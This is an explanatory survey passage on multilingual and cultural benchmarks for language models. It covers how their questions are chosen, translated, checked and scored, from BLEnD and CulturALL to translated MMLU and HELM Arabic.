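On the original questions, the small Qwen model beat a model with almost 30 times as many parameters, but it lost to that model on the harder versions. This suggests that the small model had been relying on clues in the answer options. Some of its drop may also come from the more complicated wording, which small models may process less accurately.

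### Whether general ability carries over

GaoYao is much larger than these rewritten questions, with 182,300 items in 26 languages covering 51 nations or areas. It has three layers. The general layer tests skills such as mathematics and reading in many languages. The cross-cultural layer covers ideas that many cultures share but see differently, such as dragons, which are usually evil in Western stories and lucky in Chinese ones. The monocultural layer covers things specific to one culture, such as *Chunyun*, the travel rush around Chinese New Year.

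The cross-cultural layer includes Liu and colleagues' extension of BLEnD from 16 cultures to 34. They recruited people from 18 more places to answer the questions and discarded about 41% of the raw answers as invalid or offensive.

They then ranked 23 models on each layer. The general layer's rank correlation was 0.74 with the cross-cultural layer and 0.61 with the monocultural layer. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the general and cross-cultural layers but eighth in the monocultural one, while DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from fifteenth in the general layer to fourth in the monocultural one. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that general skill in many languages doesn't guarantee deep knowledge of cultures.

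This may be true, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The monocultural layer covers only Chinese and Spanish culture, so it doesn't test whether a model knows anything about Nigeria or Turkey. Half of the models also score around 90% or more on it, so small differences affect their order, which lowers the correlation even if the same abilities matter in both layers. Chinese models may also have an advantage on the Chinese half.

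### Questions chosen to be hard

Models score much lower on several newer benchmarks, partly because the benchmarks' makers removed questions that models could already answer. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of 2,278 questions about Indian culture and daily life in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The 261 experts who made it included journalists, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies temple architecture. For each question, they listed what a good answer should include or avoid and gave each point a weight. A model judge checks answers against this list, so the benchmark can test explanations as well as single facts.

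For IndQA, OpenAI tried each question on its own strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only those that most of these models failed. It acknowledges that this could put its models at a disadvantage against other companies' models. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If an evaluator keeps only the 400 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% on them, while B still gets about 240 right, or 60%. The effect in IndQA is probably smaller, because models tend to fail on the same questions. As with INCLUDE-2.0, scores aren't comparable between languages.

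CulturALL used a similar filter. Its 2,610 tasks, in 14 languages, cover daily life in 51 countries and regions. Lin and colleagues gave each draft to three models, and if more than one solved it, annotators tried to make it harder, for example by replacing Hong Kong with a little-known hiking trail there or combining the entry rules for two cities. The researchers then removed every task that all 15 of their model set-ups solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 44.48% with web search and 37.89% without it.

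Another problem with CulturALL is that some tasks may reflect what Chinese travellers and students want to know about a country, which isn't always what matters to people who live there. All 15 annotators were volunteers, and Chinese nationals who had studied the languages handled the English, Spanish, Korean and Japanese tasks. The researchers also searched in Chinese for material, mainly on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network.

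*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the newest scores on local facts, from 21 models tested on 1,064 questions in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources, and each has one short answer that shouldn't change over time. The researchers found direct evidence in English for the answers to only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. They also pre-tested the questions on three models, and a person reviewed any question that a model got right in more than three of five attempts.

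Chen and colleagues rank the models by a score that combines two figures. C is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and G is the share it gets right among those it tries to answer:

F = 2CG / (C + G)

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% | 52.8 |
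| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 49.0 |

Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest share of wrong answers of all 21 models, but it came seventh because it so often declined to answer. Its scores of 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai may reflect this tendency more than a lack of knowledge. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the answers, including its own. Chen and colleagues limited the risk of it favouring its own answers by having it check only whether each answer matched the reference.

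The best published scores on these benchmarks can't show which kind of cultural knowledge is hardest for models, because the choice of questions differs so much:

| Benchmark | Did models affect the choice of questions? | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| BLEnD, multiple choice | No | 98.5% |
| INCLUDE | No | 79.0% (GPT-4o in 2024) |
| MSQA | Yes, people reviewed the easy ones | 68.7 (F) |
| CulturALL | Yes, people made easy ones harder, and some were removed | 44.5% |

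A score of 44% on CulturALL therefore doesn't mean that models fail most everyday tasks. An evaluator would need a random sample of what people ask to estimate how often models fail. Filtered questions are more useful for tracking progress because they leave room for improvement.

### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

*CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of research on language technology and culture, found that 72.8% of papers use language as their main stand-in for culture, and 22.2% use a country or region. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) argues that national borders don't enclose a single culture, and lists BLEnD among the benchmarks that obscure ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within countries. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) makes a similar case against using language as a stand-in for culture.

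A country is usually the right unit for questions about laws, such as voting ages. The objection to using countries is much stronger for food, family life and religion.

In BLEnD, Myung and colleagues treat West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria as separate places. They also measured how many words the answers from different places had in common. Indonesia and West Java, one of its provinces, were among the most similar pairs, while answers from Northern Nigeria shared very few words with those from Greece, Ethiopia or South Korea. An evaluator can use this kind of comparison to decide where a finer division is worth the effort, but it only shows differences between the groups someone chose to compare. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that CulturALL's regions don't account for religion, age, class, gender or education.

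*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) accepts that some use of stand-ins is unavoidable. This seems right, because researchers have to decide whom to ask before they can write an answer key. The main danger is claiming too much. If five people from one Mexican city wrote the answers, a high score shows that a model can predict what they said, but it is weak evidence that the model understands Mexican culture. Myung and colleagues admit that their annotators sometimes came from the same part of a country.

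A larger study could record each annotator's age, religion and where they live, and check how much the answers differ between these groups. If young people in Seoul and Madrid agree more with each other than with their own grandparents on some topic, country is a poor way to group answers on that topic.

### Trivia and competence

Another common criticism is that cultural benchmarks test trivia. Lin and colleagues say this of BLEnD, INCLUDE and Global MMLU, and argue that users care more about tasks like planning a trip. The criticism is a bit unfair to BLEnD, which focuses on ordinary habits that encyclopedias tend to leave out. It applies better to MSQA, where the hardest questions concern obscure institutions, history and folklore.

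Chen and colleagues reply that local facts are necessary but not sufficient. For example, a model needs to know that a festival honours the dead to reliably choose appropriate flowers for it, but it may still choose badly with that knowledge.

CulturALL gives some evidence about how much knowing the facts and reasoning from them each matter. Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 6.6 points, so missing facts were part of the problem. With web search on, allowing the same model to reason for longer raised its score by 5.2 points, so reasoning was also part of the problem. However, longer reasoning made almost no difference for GPT-5, and web search barely helped the Qwen models.

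The best way to distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure to apply it would be to test each task together with the facts it needs. For the flowers, an evaluator could ask which festival falls on that date, what people do on it, and what white chrysanthemums mean in China. If a model gets all of these right but still recommends the wrong flowers, it has trouble applying what it knows. If it gets one wrong, better information will probably help more than practice at similar tasks.

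Short answers also can't show how a model treats people. *Culture is Everywhere* criticises evaluations for failing to check whether models follow the social norms built into a language. In Korean, for example, a factually correct reply can still be rude to an older customer if its verb endings are too familiar. To detect this, evaluators need Korean speakers to read complete replies.

### Disagreement within a country

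People in the same country often give different answers to the same question. In BLEnD, the most common answer to a question got an average of 3.16 votes out of five, so nearly two in five annotators didn't give it. Only that answer counts as right in the multiple-choice version, though Myung and colleagues left out questions where no answer got more than one vote.

Five people are also too few to identify the most common answer reliably. Suppose 60% of a country's children take fruit to school as a snack and 40% take biscuits. If a researcher asks five random people what their own children take, biscuits will be the most common answer 32% of the time. With 25 people, the figure falls to 15%.

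The short-answer version of BLEnD handles disagreement among annotators by accepting any answer that one of them gave. Liu and colleagues likewise accept both beer and carbonated drinks as answers to what people drink in Malaysian nightclubs, which makes sense in a country where many people avoid alcohol. This is fairer to minorities, but a model gets full credit for an answer that only one person in five gave, and it isn't penalized for always giving only the majority's answer.

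If the differences themselves matter, an evaluator can ask the model to estimate how common each answer is. The score can then be half the total distance between the model's estimates and the real shares, which is the formula that HELM uses for bias. If the model thinks 90% of children take fruit and 10% take biscuits, its error is:

½ × (|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|) = 0.3

A perfect estimate would score 0. This also works for values, where there is no right answer but surveys can show how opinions are divided, though it requires many more respondents. If three out of five people say fruit, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 15% to 95%, compared with roughly 50% to 70% if 60 out of 100 say it.

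## Translating questions or writing new ones

Translating questions makes scores comparable between languages but keeps the content of the original. Local writers can produce questions that suit the local context better, though these may be harder in one language than in another. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had native speakers write questions in 31 languages, and the 11 models they tested scored higher in Tagalog than in all but one of the other languages. Models are not usually that good at Tagalog, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers asked easier questions.

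Of the multilingual benchmarks that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 61.4% used original text rather than translations, 13.2% used human translators, and 8.8% used Google Translate, the most popular translation program. But the multilingual tests that language model developers use most, such as versions of MMLU and GSM8K, are translations.

### A translation pipeline

Recent projects differ in the details, but a careful pipeline has roughly five steps:

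1. Mark the parts of the English item that have to stay as they are, such as web addresses, formulas and Roman numerals.
2. Translate the question and its answer options together, usually by machine.
3. Run mechanical checks for empty fields, changed numbers, text in the wrong language and answers that have slipped into the question.
4. Have a native speaker solve the translated item and correct it.
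5. Check the result against the English, for example by translating it back.

Many existing benchmarks went wrong at step 2, because their makers translated questions and options separately. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) gives an example from Winogrande, a test in which the model works out what a blank refers to. In the example, people worry that wine will ruin a bed and a blanket, but one survives, and the model must choose which. In Ukrainian, "bed" is neuter and "blanket" is feminine. An earlier translation used a neuter verb form, so a model could choose "bed" from the grammar alone. Yukhymenko and colleagues instead print all possible verb endings, which removes the clue but leaves a sentence that nobody would normally write.

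They found other faults in Ukrainian versions of MMLU. A species' long "lifespan" became a long "life cycle", and an "aquatic" organism became a "watery" one. The answer option "Only I" became "only me" because the Roman numeral was translated as a pronoun.

To avoid such faults, Yukhymenko and colleagues have a model write several translations of each item, typically five. In one of their methods, Universal Self-Improvement, the model then merges the best parts. In another, T-RANK, it ranks the five translations in five rounds, in a different order each time because models tend to favour certain positions. It then reviews them all again and corrects the winner. T-RANK takes 11 calls to the model per item, and Universal Self-Improvement takes six.

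In a worked example with the lifespan question, one of three candidate translations contained the "life cycle" mistake. The mistake appeared in the final version produced by merging but not in the one produced by T-RANK. Merging did slightly better on ordinary texts in most of the automatic comparisons, so Yukhymenko and colleagues recommend merging for short, simple texts and T-RANK for benchmarks.

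Small models scored an average of 3.4 points higher on the new Winogrande translations than on existing ones, and 0.9 points higher on MMLU. This is weak evidence of better translation, because leaked answers can also raise scores. Professional translators did better by the same imperfect measure on the Bulgarian Winogrande, where all four models scored 0.7 to 3.5 points higher on their version.

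### Checking 20 languages at once

Mechanical checks are easy to run, and they find faults that nobody would notice from the scores. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) audited EU20, a suite of five English benchmarks translated into 20 European languages with DeepL. One of the five is HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. Of its 10,042 items, 327 had empty answer options in at least one language, apparently because DeepL handled sentence fragments poorly.

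The solved examples in the prompts had problems too. For ARC, a test of school science, the examples in the English prompts matched the question's difficulty level, while the translated prompts mixed easy and hard examples, which makes English and non-English scores slightly less comparable. The examples in the translated HellaSwag prompts came from the test questions. But a question had only about a 0.1% chance of appearing among its own examples, so this could raise a score by at most 0.08 points.

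Thellmann and colleagues then estimated the quality of the translations in two ways. COMET, a program trained to predict how people would rate a translation, scored each item from 0 to 1. Three language models also marked errors in each item, and an error counted if at least two of the models marked the same kind.

| Benchmark | Median COMET score, range across languages | Items that most of the models judged free of errors |
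|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.97–0.98 | 72.6% |
| MMLU | 0.83–0.94 | 66.3% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.79–0.92 | 65.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.80–0.90 | 56.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.42–0.65 | 19.3% |

Translation quality depended more on the benchmark than on the language. Longer texts generally got lower quality scores, and HellaSwag's are the longest. In Latvian, 744 of every 1,000 HellaSwag items had an error of meaning, and across all languages the models rated 88% of such errors in HellaSwag as major. A model's low score on the Latvian HellaSwag is therefore poor evidence that it lacks common sense in that language. An evaluator with a small budget for human review should spend it on HellaSwag before ARC, or leave HellaSwag out.

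These figures are machine estimates, and people checked very few of them. Some of HellaSwag's wrong endings read oddly in English too, so a faithful translation could look like a mistake. COMET also scored DeepL's translations of MMLU higher than the human-edited ones in Global MMLU in all five languages that Thellmann and colleagues compared. This may be because DeepL's translations were better or because COMET gives their style higher scores.

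### What reviewers and back-translation miss

Human translators make mistakes as well. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems that people translated from GSM8K, and finds that one translation changed "Tuesday" to "Thursday". Whenever most of the strong models failed a translated question, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again. This method efficiently finds errors that lower scores, but it would miss the Ukrainian wine question, because models tend to get a question right when its grammar gives the answer away.

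Translating an item back into English would reveal the wrong weekday, but it works less well for faults that exist only in the other language. The neuter verb disappears in English, and a translator who reads "watery organism" in a biology question will probably write "aquatic" again. So the native speaker in step 4 should solve the item as a test-taker would, rather than just compare the two texts.

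Developers of international school tests such as PISA and TIMSS also compare pupils of equal ability who took the test in different languages, and remove questions whose difficulty shifts in translation. According to *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), nobody seems to have applied such checks systematically to language-model benchmarks. The standard method is also hard to apply to models, because it needs groups of equal ability and a model's overall performance changes with the language. A rough version is still possible. If models average 10 points lower in Ukrainian than in English, but 50 points lower on one question, a Ukrainian speaker should check that question.

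Suppose a share f of the translated items is faulty, and a model scores a on the sound items and g on the faulty ones. Its overall accuracy is:

observed accuracy = (1 − f) × a + f × g

If 10% of the items are faulty and a model can only guess among four options on those, a true accuracy of 80% is measured as 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 25% = 74.5%. An evaluator could easily mistake the missing 5.5 points for the model's weakness in the language. A second model with a true accuracy of 60% drops to 56.5% but still ranks below the first. Faults that affect all models alike have little effect on the ranking.

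### When the answer key has to change

Translation breaks agent tasks more easily than exam questions, because the agent often has to produce an exact piece of text. In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) corrected Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese machine translations of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks require actions such as searching the web or reading files.

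In one type of task, the agent has to give a chess move. The English answer "Rd5" moves a rook to the square d5, but a rook is a *Turm* in German, so an agent answering in German would correctly write "Td5". If the answer key still has "Rd5", the agent gets no credit. In another task, it has to give a country's three-letter Olympic code. Machine translation had changed the correct answer, CUB for Cuba, to the Arabic word for a lion cub. A rule to translate all answers, or none, would get one of these tasks wrong. When Caciolai and colleagues translated their own agent benchmark, they had to adapt both the expected actions and the language model that grades pieces of the agents' text.

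Kim and colleagues also moved some tasks to a Korean setting. In a question about returning bottles on an American road trip, they substituted Korean roads, metric units, a Korean recycling scheme and a date when that scheme was running. The new version is more natural for Korean users, and it stops the agent from translating the question back and solving the American one. But it is a different question, so any comparison with English depends on the reviewers' judgement that the two are equally hard. The reviewers had to correct the difficulty of a riddle with backwards text, for example, because the Korean draft had most of the sentence the right way round.

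Software first checked the language, the numbers and whether the question contained its own answer. Language models then assessed one aspect at a time, such as whether the question and answer still matched. Finally, a linguist reviewed every task, and a second linguist and a machine learning researcher checked the review. They changed from 81% of the tasks in German to all of them in Hindi.

| Model | English | Machine translation, average of five languages | After correction |
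|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.7% | 38.9% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 41.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.4% | 38.8% | 60.0% |

The average gap between English and the other languages shrank from 34 points to 13, so faulty tasks had caused more than 60% of the original gap.

Claude did best in English, while Gemini came first or tied for first in all five other languages after the corrections. With only 165 tasks, some of these differences could be due to chance.

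Kim and colleagues also found that Gemini's result changed after correction in 67.9% of tasks where reviewers had flagged a mismatch between question and answer, compared with 40.6% where they had flagged clumsy wording. The changes in the first group are mostly a good sign that the answer key had been wrong. Neither percentage measures the effect of a single fault, because many tasks had several and an agent's result can change if it tries the same task again. The difference still suggests that a project with little money should fix answer keys before polishing style.

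### Local tests and human preferences

The best-known evidence for local questions comes from Wu and colleagues. They ranked 30 models by their scores on several benchmarks and compared these rankings with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. CMMLU, a set of questions from Chinese exams, had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the ratings, while two Chinese translations of MMLU had only 0.47 and 0.49.

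Wu and colleagues conclude that local benchmarks match human judgments much better than translated benchmarks do. But all three figures are for Chinese, and CMMLU was the only local benchmark. The ratings date from December 2024. With 30 models, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 0.4 to 0.8 for CMMLU and 0.1 to 0.7 for either translation. A paired comparison could be more precise, since all three benchmarks tested the same models, but it would still cover only one language.

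Other results in the same study make the conclusion look less general. Two translated tests, MGSM (0.86) and ARC (0.82), correlated more strongly with the Chinese ratings than CMMLU did. The subject of a test apparently mattered at least as much as where its questions came from. Mathematics problems may lose little in translation, or models that are good at mathematics may also write the answers that people like.

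*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) compares only models of similar strength, so that large models beating small ones can't produce the correlation. Among these models, scores on the native benchmark INCLUDE and on a translated mathematics test both had a slightly to moderately negative correlation with ratings from the same website, by then called LMArena. INCLUDE scores also correlated almost perfectly with scores on MMLU-Pro, an English test. Local exams can therefore measure much the same general knowledge and reasoning as an English test, and neither necessarily predicts which model's Korean or Turkish people prefer to read.

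### The same questions in both directions

Hupkes and Bogoychev could separate the effects of language and content better, because they had people translate their English questions into the other 30 languages and the questions written in those languages into English. To get local questions, they started from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language and removed those on topics that are famous worldwide. Native speakers wrote short-answer questions about the remaining pages, and other speakers reviewed them. Two more people then answered each question, and the researchers dropped it if either disagreed with the original answer or found the question ambiguous. This left 500 questions per language, and the researchers used half of them for the main results.

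Replacing local questions with translated English ones did not change the ranking of the 11 models, but it changed scores in individual languages substantially, by up to 22 points for GPT-4o. With 250 questions in each set, chance alone would usually change the score in a given language by no more than about 8 points. GPT-4o's average difference across all languages was only 0.35 points because translated questions overstated its score in some languages and understated it in others.

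A developer who used the translated scores to decide which languages need work could therefore pick the wrong ones. Local scores also depend on the language in which the questions are asked. Bengali was the 26th easiest language when models answered the local questions in Bengali, but the 4th easiest when they answered the same questions in English. This suggests that the low rank came from the models' weak Bengali rather than from difficult questions. In most languages, though, models did better in the local language than in English. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average advantage was 6.1 points.

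The researchers also tried Google Translate in place of human translators. Machine translation lowered every model's average score, by 0.4 to 5.8 points, but the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.97. One would expect this if faulty items affected all the models similarly. But the ranking was fairly easy to preserve because the models' average scores on the local questions varied widely, from 2.5% to 34.4%.

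### Whether translated MMLU can stand in for a native test

Strong models tend to do well on everything, so two tests can rank models in nearly the same order even if they measure different things. *Gold vs. Translation*, which Thellmann and four colleagues published in October 2026, accounts for this when it examines proxy validity, meaning how well one test can stand in for another. The researchers gave 29 open models, ranging from 360 million to 123 billion parameters, seven native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages, and paired each test with a DeepL translation of MMLU in the same language.

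They first compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which counts pairs of models. If C is the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Four models form six pairs, so if two tests disagree about the order of one pair, Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's correlation for the same rankings is 0.8, so the two measures aren't interchangeable. In the Nordic and Baltic tests, τ with translated MMLU ranged from 0.89 for Skolprov, a set of Swedish entrance and licensing exams, to 0.51 for SwedishFacts, which covers people and events specific to Sweden. Without ties, these values would mean that Skolprov and SwedishFacts order about 94% and 75% of model pairs the same way as translated MMLU.

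To find out whether translated MMLU adds anything to what a model's size and command of the language already reveal, the researchers fitted two regressions for each native test:

Baseline: native score = a + b₁ × log(size) + b₂ × Belebele score

Extended: native score = a + b₁ × log(size) + b₂ × Belebele score + b₃ × translated MMLU score

Belebele is a reading test with the same passages and questions in every language, and it serves here as a proxy for how well a model reads each language. R² is the share of the variation in models' native scores that a regression explains. If translated MMLU measures something that the native test also measures, R² should be clearly higher in the extended regression than in the baseline.

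| Native test | Culturally sensitive items | τ | R², baseline | R², extended | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 14% | 0.89 | 0.856 | 0.984 | Robust |
| School exams (Estonian) | 45% | 0.88 | 0.954 | 0.979 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 69% | 0.87 | 0.890 | 0.965 | Robust |
| Quizzes from the broadcaster NRK (Norwegian) | 86% | 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.975 | Robust |
| Citizenship and residence tests (Danish) | 95% | 0.82 | 0.951 | 0.960 | Marginal |
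| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 17% | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.877 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 98% | 0.51 | 0.353 | 0.388 | Null |

The rise in R² is easy to misread because it depends on how much the baseline left unexplained. It is 0.035 for SwedishFacts, where the evidence is null, and only about 0.024 for the Estonian school exams, where the evidence is robust. The baseline had already accounted for 95.4% of the differences on the Estonian exams. Translated MMLU accounted for more than half of the remainder there, 89% on Skolprov and 5% on SwedishFacts.

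A pairing counts as robust if it passes three tests. The improvement must be statistically significant, and the 95% interval for b₃ must exclude zero when the researchers repeatedly resample the models. The result must also stay positive and significant each time they leave out one of the 17 model families. Marginal pairings show a significant improvement but fail at least one of the other two tests. For example, the Danish result is no longer significant when they leave out the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models. In the null case, SwedishFacts, the improvement is not significant and the interval for b₃ includes zero.

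### Shared content and the share of cultural questions

In the table, translated MMLU does not consistently work worse as the share of culturally sensitive questions rises. The result is robust for the Norwegian quizzes, where 86% of questions are culturally sensitive, but marginal for the Estonian part of INCLUDE, where 17% are.

*Gold vs. Translation* explains the pattern mainly by how much content the tests share. About 85% of the Skolprov questions are in subjects that at least roughly match subjects in MMLU. Swedish and American medical licensing exams cover much of the same medicine, so a model that does well on one should do well on the other. Danish citizenship questions count as social science, but MMLU has no real counterpart to them, and knowing how the US Senate works helps little with a question about the Danish parliament.

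A label such as "culturally sensitive" doesn't show whether models that know the material in MMLU also tend to have the local knowledge. The Norwegian quizzes cover culture, geography and current affairs, and models with good general knowledge may have learned much of this from their training text.

This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it. Four of the seven native tests had no subject labels to match with MMLU's, so the researchers couldn't measure the overlap the same way for every pairing. The Estonian part of INCLUDE also has only 224 questions, so its scores are noisy. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 3.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for the 1,614 Estonian school exam questions. This noise could lower the correlation even if the content matched well.

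SwedishFacts differs from the other tests in content, and it is also the only one where the model has to write an answer instead of choosing an option. Some models may have learned the Swedish facts but write answers that the scoring rule rejects, while others may do well on multiple choice by ruling out unlikely options. The weak result could come from the local content, the format, or both.

Results from MultiLoKo suggest that question format matters. Hupkes and Bogoychev used open-ended questions for both their local and translated sets, and the models ranked in the same order on both. But they ranked the models by averages over many languages, which could hide changes in Swedish alone. Adding answer options to SwedishFacts, or removing them from Skolprov questions that make sense without them, would test the effect of format directly.

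Translated MMLU may still be related to knowledge of Sweden despite the null result. The 95% interval for b₃ runs from −0.10 to 0.33, so there could be a useful relationship that 29 models are too few to detect. When the researchers added each model's English MMLU score as a third control, the resampled interval was 0.06 to 0.48, but the main significance test still showed no clear improvement.

Even the robust pairings are a poor basis for choosing a single model. Translated MMLU and Skolprov had the same five models at the top, but only one model was in the top three on both. Four of the other six pairings also had only one top-three model in common. The correlations are high partly because the models vary so much in size. Almost any test will rank a model with 70 billion parameters above one with 600 million, but an evaluator choosing among three strong models has no such easy comparisons.

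### A rule for deciding

The choice between translating and writing should depend on what the evaluator will do with the scores:

| Purpose | Questions to use |
|---|---|
| Compare one model's ability in several languages | Translated items, with a native speaker's check in each language |
| Cut a long list of models for one language | Translated items, if they cover the subjects that users need |
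| Choose among the last few models | Translated items for general subjects, and new ones for local subjects |
| Decide whether a model is good enough to launch | The same mixture, in the format of the real product |
| Find out what a model knows about a place | New questions by people who live there |

Translation is enough if the source test already covers the knowledge that matters, its correct answers still hold where the translation will be used, and native speakers who check the translation find few errors. More careful translation can't make up for missing content, so even a perfect Danish translation of MMLU would have no questions about Danish residence permits.

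Suppose a Lithuanian health insurer wants a model to answer its customers' questions. The insurer can translate existing test questions on anatomy, drug interactions and percentages, although a pharmacist should check whether any answers depend on American brand names or guidelines. It has to write new questions, perhaps 200 of them, on reimbursements, waiting periods and which prescriptions a patient can renew online. If the leading model then scores 88% on the translated questions and 61% on the new ones, the insurer should not let it answer reimbursement questions until the model can look up the rules.

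Before using the translated part, the insurer should have Lithuanian speakers solve 100 randomly chosen items. If 10 are faulty, the true share of faulty items could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. At 18%, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score only about 70% on four-option questions, so reviewing every item would be worth the money.

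## Running and scoring the tests in many languages

An evaluator can change a model's score by dozens of points without changing the questions. In 2022, Liang and colleagues gave Meta's OPT-175B the same HellaSwag items in two formats. When they showed the model each ending separately and took the one to which it assigned the highest probability, it got 79.1% right. When they listed all four endings with letters and asked for a letter, it got 30.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

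No single format suited every model. On OpenBookQA, the elementary science test, the choice of format also decided which of two models looked better:

| How the model sees the options | OPT-175B | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| One at a time, adjusted for how probable each option is by itself | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| All together, with letters | 30.9% | 69.6% |

Today's chat models routinely answer multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so a collapse like OPT's is now unlikely in English. But testing in other languages involves decisions that don't arise in English.

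### The choices behind HELM Arabic

Stanford CRFM combined seven existing benchmarks in HELM Arabic, its December 2025 leaderboard. Two of them, including *ArabicMMLU* (2024), consist of school exams, and one is a human translation of MMLU. The other four cover grammar, safety, answering questions from a passage, and a mixture of older tasks. CRFM published four decisions about how to run the benchmarks.

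The first was to label the answer options with Arabic letters, because this is closer to how people use models in Arabic. This probably lowered some models' scores. In the tests for *ArabicMMLU*, open models did best with English instructions and Latin letters, and the models built for Arabic handled Arabic letters best. Those models are old, so the effect may be smaller now.

The scoring program has to recognise the letters that the model answers with, even if the prompt uses different ones. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) labelled the options with Latin letters, but a small Arabic model called Jais often answered with the Arabic equivalents. Counting only Latin letters, rather than both alphabets, changed its chosen option on 35.4% of 4,927 Arabic medical questions. The share of questions on which it chose C fell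 from 60% to 29%, but its accuracy hardly changed (29.7% instead of 30.8%) because it was not much better than guessing either way. A simple check is to add up the probability that the model gives to all the letters the program recognises. For Jais in Arabic, the total was 0.48 with Latin letters alone and 0.93 with both alphabets.

CRFM also left worked examples out of the prompt, which is called zero-shot prompting, because it wanted harder tasks and all its models had been trained to follow instructions. In *ArabicMMLU*, examples raised the scores of models without such training by 2 to 10 points but lowered the scores of two models that had it, so leaving examples out doesn't always make a test harder.

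An evaluator who does include examples has to choose their language. In *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025), examples in the tested low-resource language did better than a mixture of languages in 22 of 24 comparisons, and both did better than English examples. The choice of examples can also matter. Liang and colleagues found that the same OpenAI model scored 38%, 61% and 64% on one question-answering test with three different sets of examples. All the models tended to vary more on that test than on others. Across all the tests, the typical difference between the best and worst set was below 3 points for 24 of 28 models. Translating one set of examples into every tested language is the safest way to compare languages.

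The third decision was to use at most 1,000 randomly chosen items from each subset, so that the subsets would be more equal in size. This reduces precision only slightly, since at 80% accuracy, 1,000 items give a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way.

The last decision probably matters most for current models, many of which can write out their reasoning before they answer. CRFM switched this off where it could and excluded models that always reason. This makes the conditions more equal, but it leaves out some models that people use and may understate what others can do.

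In *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, reasoning improved translation in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also helped most models spot grammatical errors, but made some worse at it. The HELM Arabic ranking may therefore not apply to a company that plans to leave reasoning on.

Arabic.AI's LLM-X had the highest average score and came first on six of the seven benchmarks. Arabic.AI also helped produce the leaderboard, which is a reason for some caution. However, CRFM publishes every prompt and answer, so outsiders can check the scoring or repeat the tests with other settings. Open models built specifically for Arabic did worse than the rest, but the newest of them dated from October 2024.

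The first version of the leaderboard also had a bug that left the passage out of the prompt for some questions about a passage. CRFM corrected this in June 2026, and some scores changed slightly. Reading a few complete prompts from each benchmark before the run would probably have revealed the mistake.

### Which language the model works in

The instructions, the model's reasoning and its answer can each be in a different language from the question. Burkert and colleagues wrote their instructions in English, partly because many multilingual products do the same. English instructions also made models more likely to answer "Yes" or "No" in English, which is easier for software to score.

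But tests with English instructions can understate a model's ability. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* found that instructions in the tested language substantially improved grammar scores in low-resource languages. When Lin and colleagues translated whole CulturALL tasks into English, not just the instructions, accuracy fell from 44.5% to 36.4%, perhaps because the translations lost some of the local context. If the test is for a particular product, the instructions should be in the language the product will use.

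Researchers can choose the language a model reasons in by writing the first few words of its reasoning. *Language Matters* (2025) used this method on MMLU questions in several languages. One model got 59.8% of the Swahili questions right when it reasoned in English, but 23.8% when it reasoned in Swahili. The second score is slightly worse than guessing, so the model may often have failed to reach a usable answer. Another model did about equally well both ways, with 61.1% and 62.2%. On the Spanish questions, the same two models lost at most three points by reasoning in Spanish. An evaluator who wants a model's best result should therefore let it choose its reasoning language, or test both English and the language of the questions.

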